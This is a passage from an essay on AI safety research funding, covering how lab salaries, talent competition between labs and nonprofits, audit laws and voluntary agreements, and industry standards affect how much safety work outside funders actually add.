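| $150,000 | 6.7 |
| $300,000 | 3.3 |
| $450,000 (triple) | 2.2 |
| $600,000 (quadruple) | 1.7 |

A funder that had to match a lab's offer in full would get about a quarter to a third as much research for its money. Most nonprofits probably don't have to match it, because some researchers accept lower pay for work they believe in. When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, it offered ten leading researchers far less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But this was before the current boom, and the people who still accept such offers may not have the skills a project needs.

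Higher pay can also raise safety spending without adding any research, as Goolsbee argued about federal research budgets. In early 2026 OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job listed at $555,000 (*OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026)). If Anthropic then hired a replacement from a nonprofit, and the nonprofit could not replace that person, OpenAI would have one more safety researcher and the nonprofit one fewer, leaving the field's total unchanged.

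Outside grants could add to this pressure. If foundations fund 50 new positions in a field with about 600 technical specialists, some hires will come from labs or other nonprofits, which may raise pay to keep their staff. A funder can partly avoid this by training newcomers or hiring from neighbouring fields. Labs may later hire some of those trainees, but the funder still gains if they work on safety there and the lab would not otherwise have filled the post.

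### Spending required by law or agreement

The law and a lab's own agreements limit how far it can cut safety spending. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under a voluntary agreement with the White House, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

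Suppose a rule required a lab to spend at least $40 million a year on safety, and the lab was spending $50 million. If outside research made the lab want to cut $25 million, it could cut only $10 million. If the lab had instead wanted to spend only $30 million even without outside research, it would already be spending the required $40 million, and outside research would not change that.

These rules are looser than that example because they require a team or an audit rather than a particular budget. OpenAI could meet the White House deadline with far fewer than the 200 people in Olson's count. A lab could also pay for its audit by cutting long-term research that no rule protects. A minimum share of computing power would be harder to get around. Gan cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve such a share for safety research that labs conduct openly. The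 required amount would grow with the lab's budget, although the lab would still have some freedom to decide what counts as safety research.

Required audits could also lead foundations to move their money to other safety research, if companies start paying for tests that philanthropy now supports. This crowding out would be useful if the audits were as good as the tests they replaced. But an auditor that depends on a lab for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so foundations may want to keep funding some testers that take no money from the labs.

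The effect of safety standards on labs' spending depends largely on who sets them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body only requires what its members already do, it will not make them spend more, but it could stop them from cutting back when outside funders take on more of the work, provided they cannot easily lower the standard later.
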